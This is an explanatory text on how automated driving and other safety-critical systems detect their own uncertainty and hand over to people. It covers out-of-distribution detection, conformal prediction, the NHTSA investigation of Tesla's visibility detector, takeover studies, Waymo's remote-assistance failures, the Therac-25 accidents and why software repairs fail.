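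A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned that every pixel value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance *v*, the average logarithm of the probability density is −½ ln(2π) − *v*/2 per pixel. Data like the training data have *v* = 1 and score −1.42. Unfamiliar data with *v* = 0.25 score −1.04, so the model rates them as more probable even though it was not trained on anything like them. Pictures of house numbers are flat and plain, with colours near the middle of the range in CIFAR-10. Fog also flattens a picture, so a detector of this type might well rate a foggy street as more ordinary than a clear one, though Nalisnick and colleagues did not test that.

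Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe one way around this failure in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare the model's score with that of a second model that captures mainly background, which removes much of the advantage of plain images. But there is a more basic limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that if familiar and foreign inputs overlap, a detector trained only on familiar data can't approach the best possible performance against every kind of foreign data.

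A dark patch on the road 150 metres ahead may be a shadow or a dead animal, and at that distance the pixels are the same. If most such patches are shadows, the detector should ignore them, and if most are animals, it should flag them. The training data contain the shadows but not the animals, so more of the same data can't show which is more common. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be learned under some conditions, for instance when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, so for driving, the no-overlap condition is the harder one to meet. A detector can still be useful against the foreign objects its designers have thought of, but these results rule out a general guarantee.

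### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and fixes in advance how often the set will contain the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe a simple version for classifiers in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Engineers take, for example, 99 labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. They score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class, so a high score means the classifier did badly. Then they sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. If it is 0.85, the set for a new input will contain every class to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 15%.

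Such sets contain the correct class at least 90% of the time. The new input also has a score, though nobody can compute it without knowing the correct class. Adding it to the 99 old scores makes 100. If the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking a rank from 1 to 90, which puts the correct class in the set. This holds even if the network is badly calibrated. A set with two or more classes can then be used to flag the input as uncertain.

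However, the 90% is an average over all inputs. If nine tenths of the driving is in clear weather and the rest is in fog, the sets can be right 95% of the time in clear weather and only 45% of the time in fog, and still average 90%. Moving a car from Phoenix to a city with snow also breaks the assumption of exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions, but engineers must know, or estimate well, how much the likelihood of each input has changed.

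The method fails on the sofa from the previous section. The classifier gave both other classes less than the 15% cut-off, so the sofa's set contains only "vehicle", and the car gets one confident answer and no flag.

### Second opinions

Another approach is to use an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks. Engineers train the networks separately, often on the same data but from different random starting points. If five networks each give "vehicle" 90%, the average is 90%. If two of them instead give 90% to "bicycle", the only other class, the average for "vehicle" drops to 58%, so the disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles performed best under distribution shift on most measures, and a handful of networks was enough. But every method's probabilities got worse as the shift grew. An ensemble flags only the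 inputs on which its networks disagree, and if the training data contained no sofas, all five networks may classify a sofa as a vehicle.

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the main one as it works. It may apply a simple rule, for example that a solid object can't vanish between one camera frame and the next. This rule would catch the error if the software detected a pedestrian and then lost track of them, but not if it never detected them.

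A monitor with its own sensors can catch more errors. Uber's test car in Tempe came with one, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. According to the NTSB's report on the crash, Volvo later tested its own product by simulating the approach with the braking system switched on. In the simulation, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

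Redundant sensors extend the same idea. Pairing a camera with radar is valuable because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Glare blinds a camera but not radar, which sends out its own radio waves and also works through fog and dust. But radar captures shapes poorly, so the camera is needed for those.

### Common causes

Suppose two checks each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model. With *q* for the share of cases that each check misses and *β* for the share of those misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is about

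*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the probability that both checks miss an error is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 in 10,000. That is about eleven times what it would be if the checks failed independently, though only one miss in ten has a common cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss, per 10,000 | Three checks all miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
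| 0% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 50 |

The last column covers the case where the common cause makes the third check fail too. There, a third check adds almost nothing once the common share reaches 10%, and the money would be better spent on finding the common cause.

Aerospace engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested how far errors are independent in ordinary software written this way. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, using the same specification, to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran all of them on a million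 random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, but they had gone wrong on the same hard parts of the problem, sometimes by making quite different mistakes.

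Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed in about 700 cases per million, and that two or more members of a randomly chosen trio failed together in about 37. Voting would therefore have made failure about 19 times rarer, but it would have made it more than 600 times rarer if the programs' errors had been independent. Critics, including Avizienis, who had helped to devise the technique, objected that the experiment had not followed the technique's development rules. One experiment with students can't establish *β* for other systems, but it does refute the idea that separate authorship is enough to make errors independent. Networks trained on the same pictures probably have even more in common than students who learned from different teachers.

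### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system to go with the change. This is a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver in time to act. Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating whether the monitor does this in glare, fog and airborne dust, which the car can't clear for itself the way its wipers clear rain.

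NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation based on four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, seven from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla. In the only fatal crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

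In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the detector either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the detector meant to check the car's perception failed too.

The detector may fail for the same reason as the system it checks. NHTSA has not published how the detector works, but Tesla calls two versions of it "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", names that suggest it estimates visibility from the camera pictures. If so, whatever spoils the pictures also spoils the evidence that something is wrong. Even the driver isn't a fully independent check, because low sun that washes out a camera can also dazzle them through the same windscreen.

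The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its mandatory report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and the update would presumably not have changed the other six. These figures don't measure how often the detector catches poor visibility in general, because investigators collected only cases that ended in a crash. They would not have included a foggy drive on which the driver got a warning and slowed down. When NHTSA opened the analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

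The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. For example, engineers can't search crash records for fog if nobody has labelled it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

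### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the cars less safe. Fred Lambert's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (Electrek, 2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". The argument has some merit, because the software must choose what to do when two sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer real obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. Waiting until both agree reduces false braking but misses more real obstacles. A crude radar that mistakes bridges for stopped lorries could make either rule worse than a good camera alone.

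Musk conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Lambert, an open critic of Tesla, answers that such radars are now common. If he is right, Musk's argument is weaker when applied to new cars, but that would not make the older radar worth keeping.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also offered a technical response, which it called "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If it works, it removes a cause of failure instead of just detecting it. The claim doesn't cover fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

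*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's overall collision figures for twelve months in North America. Cars with FSD engaged had one major collision per 6.0 million miles, compared with one per 0.66 million for the average US driver. Teslas that people drove themselves with the active safety features on had one per 2.0 million, so on this fairer comparison FSD's advantage is about threefold, not ninefold. Nobody has independently audited the numbers. They describe the car together with its supervising driver, and an average over all roads and weather can't show how the detector performs in fog, for the same reason that a 90% conformal guarantee can't.

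### What NHTSA asked for, and where the case stands

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, asks Tesla for the classification threshold of each version of the detector and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct non-alarms and missed detections. An outsider could calculate a detection rate from those counts. Tesla must also state how many of its training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it appears and then to issue an alert.

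Several of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern the balance between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed, from April 2023 on, to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A quieter alert doesn't change the detection rate, but it may lower the share of flags that lead to recovery.

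Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Lambert, writing in Electrek, infers that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. This is a guess based only on the title, as Lambert partly admits, and the document is not public. Much of Tesla's other material in the file is not public either. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, so no public version of it exists.

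Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the radar document, photon-counting and the false-alarm trade-off. The analysis was apparently still open in the autumn, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, describes it as ongoing. No recall or closure has come to light since.

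An engineering analysis is the stage after which NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. It is not a finding of defect, and the July letter still uses the term "alleged defect". Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can show that a detector sometimes fails to warn when it should. NHTSA decides whether such failures are frequent or avoidable enough to count as a defect under US law, and Tesla can contest the decision.

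## What happens after a system flags that it is unsure?

A driving system that flags a problem usually hands control to a driver in the car, asks a person elsewhere for advice, or stops. Each response needs time and information, and without them the system may not recover.

| Response | Time needed | Information needed | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing control to a driver | Several seconds, often more if the driver was reading or asleep | What the car can no longer do and where the danger is | The driver reacts late, wrongly or not at all |
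| Asking a remote person | Time to reach a free agent, plus time to look and answer | A clear view of the scene and a precise question | The answer is wrong or comes too late |
| Stopping | A few seconds of braking, longer to reach a good place | Where the car can stand without causing danger | The car blocks the road or another vehicle hits it |

Designers can combine these responses. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* is a simulator study of people who had just woken up. The car raised the backrest and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously, and the car came to a standstill when the 30 seconds ended.

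### Handing control to a driver

Most research on handovers uses simulators, but DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden used a real car on a test track. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports that 49 people sat at the wheel for 40 minutes while a safety driver in the passenger seat steered with a concealed joystick. The participants believed that the car was driving itself at Level 3 and could read or write e-mails, as that level allows.

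When the car asked participants to take over, they had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average. A few minutes later, it drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning. Nobody took over in time. Six reacted late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late to do so or not at all. Every participant had experienced the request first, so they already knew the car could need help. But a slow drift is hard to notice while reading, so the missing alert may not explain the whole difference.

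At 120 km/h, a car covers 170 metres in 5.1 seconds, and a takeover request that gives the driver less time than that may be useless. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations where they left their lane. Both issued the request only about half a second before they crossed the line. The study gives 2.72 seconds as the average reaction time, so hardly any driver who relied on the request could have recovered.

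Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied only silent failures in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). Twenty people each completed 192 simulator trials of 15 seconds, in which the steering began to drift on a bend at about 18 miles per hour. They took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. If they did nothing, the car would leave the road after about 2 to 20 seconds.

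The drivers did well, leaving the road in only nine trials (0.25%). When the drift was gentler, they responded more slowly, by about 0.64 seconds for each extra second they had to respond. By the fitted line, they took about 1.1 seconds on average when they had 2.2 seconds, and 2.7 seconds when they had 4.7. In half the trials, they also had to listen for certain letters, which reduced their safety margin by about a tenth of a second.

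Mole and colleagues then used these results to simulate other drivers. With 2 seconds available, the model predicted that 1.3% of failures would take the car off the road, or 4.4% if the driver was listening for letters. The researchers treat these predictions as a best case, because their participants faced repeated failures, saw no traffic and had little reason to look away. When a system requests a handover, surprise adds about a second to the driver's reaction time. Adding a second in the model raised the share of failures that took the car off the road to more than 75% on typical bends on a rural road and a motorway.

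Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023), in *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, tested failures with and without a warning. Their 24 drivers played a puzzle game on a tablet while supervising a simulated car. In four of six failures, a light, sound or vibration warned them 2 to 3 seconds beforehand. Drivers reacted within 5 seconds of these failures, but took roughly 15 to 20 seconds to react to the two without a warning. This difference was much larger than the head start the warnings gave.

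That comparison is also confounded. All the drivers met the failures in the same order, and the two failures without a warning involved boxes on the road and a curve, so they differed from the others in more than the lack of a cue. Rodriguez Paras and Ferris call the difference a pattern and draw no firm conclusion about which kind of cue is best. In addition, every warning in the experiment was correct, so drivers had no reason to hesitate.

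Reaction times to silent failures varied across these experiments. Mole's participants, who were watching the road and expecting trouble, took a second or two to react to the sharper drifts. People playing a puzzle game took far longer, and many of those occupied with a book or e-mails never noticed the failure. An alert probably helps most when the driver has stopped watching the road, which is also when the driver needs the most time to understand it again.

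A driver may react quickly and still be too late. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car that reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, but all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. An alert may change little if the failure seems minor. In *Under pressure*, six drivers resumed control after the turn signals silently stopped working and nine did after an explicit failure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

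Drivers on real roads often take over without a request from the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many Level 2 interventions therefore have no request from which to measure reaction time. Some of these interventions may correct errors the system did not flag, and a log of the car's alerts would miss them.

Another approach is to show the driver what the software has detected, so that the driver can notice anything it missed. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers. A display on the windscreen drew boxes around detected objects, showed the car's planned path, or did both. In a silent failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the path might run straight through them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the path most increased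 their trust. The analysis suggests that better awareness led to better takeovers. Such a display only helps a driver who is looking at the road, so it suits Level 2 better than Level 3.

### Asking a remote person

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but a remote agent can advise it on problems that can wait. After a Waymo car braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An agent who needs several seconds to understand a scene could not have done the braking.

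A car that has already stopped gives the agent more time. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus.

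The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, but there was no crash.

The car had good reason to be unsure, and it was right to stop. The agent's wrong answer then led it to pass the bus illegally. In the earlier formula, the lowest value *r* can take is zero, which represents a failure to recover. This case was worse, because asking for help introduced an error that the car had so far avoided. Suppose cars stop correctly for 1,000 loading buses and send this question each time. If agents are right 99% of the time and the cars follow every answer, ten cars will drive past a loading bus.

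One of the two possible wrong answers is also much more dangerous than the other. If an agent wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits longer than necessary, but if the agent wrongly says that they are not, the car may drive into the path of a child. Requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that sends the car past a bus could help, although two people looking at the same poor picture might well make the same mistake.

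The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. It had not determined a probable cause when it published the account in March 2026. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's page gives only the order of events. Waymo had issued a recall over school buses in December 2025, a month before the incident. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication.

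### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

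Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

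Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, they can keep up. If that doubles to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. Cars usually request help at different times for different reasons, but the power cut caused many of them to request it at once.

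The delays can also compound, because a waiting car may block the next one. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Agents may then have to move cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for emergency crews. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and was now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

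The software update is meant to reduce the number of flags, which makes sense if most of them were unnecessary. But after the change, a car that misjudges a dark junction is less likely to ask anyone first, so more of the remaining errors could go unflagged. Waymo did not publish how many flags the cars sent, how long they waited or how often an agent corrected a car's plan. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much protection the checks gave.

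The power cut also shows the limits of stopping as a fallback. A car travelling at 50 km/h can brake gently to a halt in about five seconds, but it may stop in the middle of a junction or block a fire engine. Pulling over is usually better, but the car needs working perception and a free space. The software can also fail to act on what it detects, as when a robotaxi detected flood water and kept driving.

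### A warning that explains nothing

A flag can reach the right person immediately and still be useless if that person doesn't know what it means. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what the machine's operators saw.

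When the software detected a problem, it could shut the machine down with a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset, or a "treatment pause", after which the operator could press the P key to continue, up to five times. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side described this as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the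 same message.

The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Simulations later suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died from complications of the overdose five months after the treatment. The operator could not see or hear that he was hurt, because he was in a shielded room where the intercom was broken and someone had unplugged the video monitor. The dose reading wrongly suggested that he needed more radiation. A very strong beam could overload the chambers that measured the dose, and the software did not tell the operator when this happened.

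Operators had also learned to carry on after warnings because they were so frequent. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which did not affect patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

The same habit had contributed to an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The display showed "no dose" after each pause, and the operator pressed P four times. A technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator then asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), to have the machine suspend treatment after any dose-rate malfunction, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

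The warnings gave engineers little help either. AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction, but it suspected a small switch and claimed its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later, it fatally overdosed another patient and displayed the same code. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that editing the prescription quickly triggered the malfunction.

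The Therac-20, an older model, had the same software error as the Therac-25 but also had separate protective circuits. At a teaching centre in Chicago, students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions repeatedly blew its fuses and shut it down. The circuits kept the beam from turning on, so patients were safe even though nobody knew what was wrong. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for this protection until AECL recalled it in 1987 and added hardware safeguards.

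### Why a system can't simply flag more

Engineers can make a detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer dangers, but when danger is rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 moments is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of the dangerous moments but also 1% of the safe ones. In a million moments, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

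In general, if *π* is the share of moments that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If each moment lasts one second, a dangerous one occurs about once every 2.8 hours of driving. The table shows how the false-alarm rate affects the driver's experience, with the detection rate fixed at 99%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
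|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 an hour | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 9% |
| 0.01% | About one every 3 hours | 50% |
| 0.001% | About one every 28 hours | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change these shares. The detector in the first row needs a hundred times fewer false alarms for half its alarms to be right. It could wait for two alarms in consecutive seconds before alerting anyone. If the alarms were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and still catch 98% of dangers. But a shadow that looks like an obstacle now will probably look like one a second later, and a car at 50 km/h will have travelled another 14 metres.

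Extra alarms can also reduce the share of flags that lead to recovery. Suppose a more sensitive detector raises *d* from 90% to 99%, but drivers tired of false alarms now recover from only 60% of flagged errors instead of 90%. The product *dr* falls from 0.81 to 0.59, so 41 out of every 100 errors go unrecovered, compared with 19 before. These numbers are invented, but the Therac-25 operators who routinely pressed P show how such a decline can happen.

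A single false alarm may have the opposite effect. In DEKRA's experiment, some participants received a takeover request for no apparent reason. The share of time they spent watching the road and the car's controls rose from 35% to about 44%. Their trust in the car did not fall significantly more than the trust of people whose request came with an explanation. The experiment tested only one false alarm in a 40-minute drive, so it can't show how people would respond to 36 an hour.

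An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. When 1% of alarms are right, responding to all of them is worthwhile if the harm avoided in a real danger is more than about 100 times the harm caused by one response. Easing off the accelerator may well meet that condition. Sudden braking is riskier, because the car behind may not stop in time and the driver may be unable to override it. In the simulator study mentioned above, 25 of the 32 drivers could not override needless automatic braking with the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received the kind of explanation found in a car's manual.

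## Why can a repair fail when the engineers know the fault?

After a failure, engineers look for the fault that caused it and change the software. This usually works, but it can fail for five common reasons. The engineers may know some cases of the failure but not the rest, or the failure may have several causes. Other parts of the system may depend on the part they changed. The change may replace one error with the opposite error. Or the failure may be so rare that nobody can tell whether the repair worked.

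### How often repairs go wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of the fixes that developers had made to large operating systems after release, including Linux, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were wrong and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs were wrong most often, at 39%. These bugs depend on the order in which parts of a program running at the same time act, so they may appear in one run and not in the next. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the wrong fixes.

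*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software development blog, quotes a lower estimate from the software analyst Capers Jones, who says roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications. His figure doesn't count fixes that merely leave part of the old defect in place, which may explain some of the gap. Both sets of figures are old and concern code that people wrote by hand.

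Whether a repair is worth this risk depends on how much trouble the fault would otherwise cause. Edward Adams of IBM studied this in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), using design errors that customers had reported from 1975 to 1980. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of these faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter such a fault, but with 10,000 machines in use, it would cause an error about every six months.

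Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, expresses the same rate as once in 60,000 months of operation. He concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures. That doesn't follow if Adams's figure of one third is a share of faults rather than of failures, since faults this rare cause far less than a third of failures. Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users met early.

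A short calculation shows why repairing the rest may not pay. Suppose a fault causes *λ* failures a month, and a repair removes it but has a probability *b* of adding a new fault that causes *μ* failures a month. On average, the repair lowers the failure rate by

*λ* − *bμ*.

If *b* is Jones's 7% and a new fault causes one failure in 1,000 months, then *bμ* is one failure in about 14,300 months. Repairing a fault that causes failures less often than that makes the software worse on average, and Adams's rarest third are well below that rate. The 1,000 months is an invented figure, but Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams for evidence that some large systems do reach a stage at which another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

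The calculation counts all failures as equally bad, so it doesn't justify leaving a rare fault that can kill someone unfixed. But a bad fix can also kill someone, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm it can do has no upper limit.

### One case of a larger set

A bug report describes one or a few inputs that the software handled incorrectly. The engineers have to work out which other inputs would fail for the same reason, and if their repair misses some of them, the software will still fail on those.

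Suppose a billing program crashes when a customer signs a one-year contract on 29 February 2024, because 29 February 2025 doesn't exist. An engineer adds a rule that ends such contracts on 28 February. The rule correctly prevents that crash but leaves the underlying fault, which is that the program adds a period to a date without checking that the new date exists. A one-month contract signed on 31 January still crashes it.

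Engineers can infer a lot about a bridge from nearby cases, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, and seldom because some measurable stress is too great. The billing program handles a one-month contract signed on 28 January 2025 but crashes on one signed a day later.

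An engineer can at least read the billing program and reason about which dates will break it, but a learned model has no line of code that defines a sofa. Its engineers may have fifty pictures of sofas that it mistook for shadows, but they can't work out from its millions of internal numbers which other pictures it will get wrong.

### Several causes of one symptom

People report failures by what they can see, and different faults can produce the same visible failure. For example, an online shop might charge the wrong price in 10 of every 10,000 orders. Six of these orders use an out-of-date price list, three apply a discount twice and one rounds a currency conversion wrongly. Fixing the price list removes that fault completely, but four in every 10,000 orders are still charged the wrong price, and those customers see the same bug as before.

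One fault can also hide another. If the shop's program crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign address, it never runs its faulty currency conversion. After engineers fix the crash, the program shows wrong prices for the first time, although the conversion error was already there.

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) examines Microsoft Windows bug reports that developers closed and later reopened, which can be a sign of ineffective fixes. But a reopened report doesn't show whether the repair was bad or correctly fixed only one of several causes. At worst, engineers remove something unrelated to the failure, as the makers of the Therac-25 probably did when they blamed a switch for the overdose in Hamilton.

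### Parts that depend on each other

A repair can be correct in itself and still harm the system, because other parts have adapted to the fault. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an input signal that is consistently off. A model trained on that signal has probably learned to compensate for the error. If someone then corrects the signal without telling the model's engineers, the model keeps compensating for an error that no longer exists.

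For example, suppose a sensor reports every distance 10% too short. An object 50 metres away appears at 45, and the braking model learns to multiply by about 1.11, which gives 50 again. After an engineer repairs the sensor, it reports 50 metres and the model turns this into 55.6. The car now overestimates the distance by more than five metres, even though the sensor is more accurate than before and every part has passed its own test.

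The wider problem is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all of a model's internal weights together, so the right value for each one depends on the others. For example, a model might estimate house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Large houses tend to have more rooms, so training divides the effect of size on price between the two weights. If engineers correct some wrong room counts and retrain the model, the weight on floor area changes too, which shifts the estimates even for houses whose room counts were already right. Changing the training settings or the choice of data has the same effect.

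"Everything" is a slight exaggeration, since many outputs may change too little to matter. Repairs are still difficult in practice because engineers don't know in advance which outputs will change a lot.

Improving one model can even make a group of models worse. For example, three models might vote on ten pictures. Model A is wrong on pictures 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6 and 7. No two models are wrong on the same picture, so the majority is always right. Engineers then reduce A's errors from three to one, on picture 4. B is also wrong on that picture, so A and B outvote C, and the group makes its first mistake. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can happen when the remaining errors overlap more than the old ones did.

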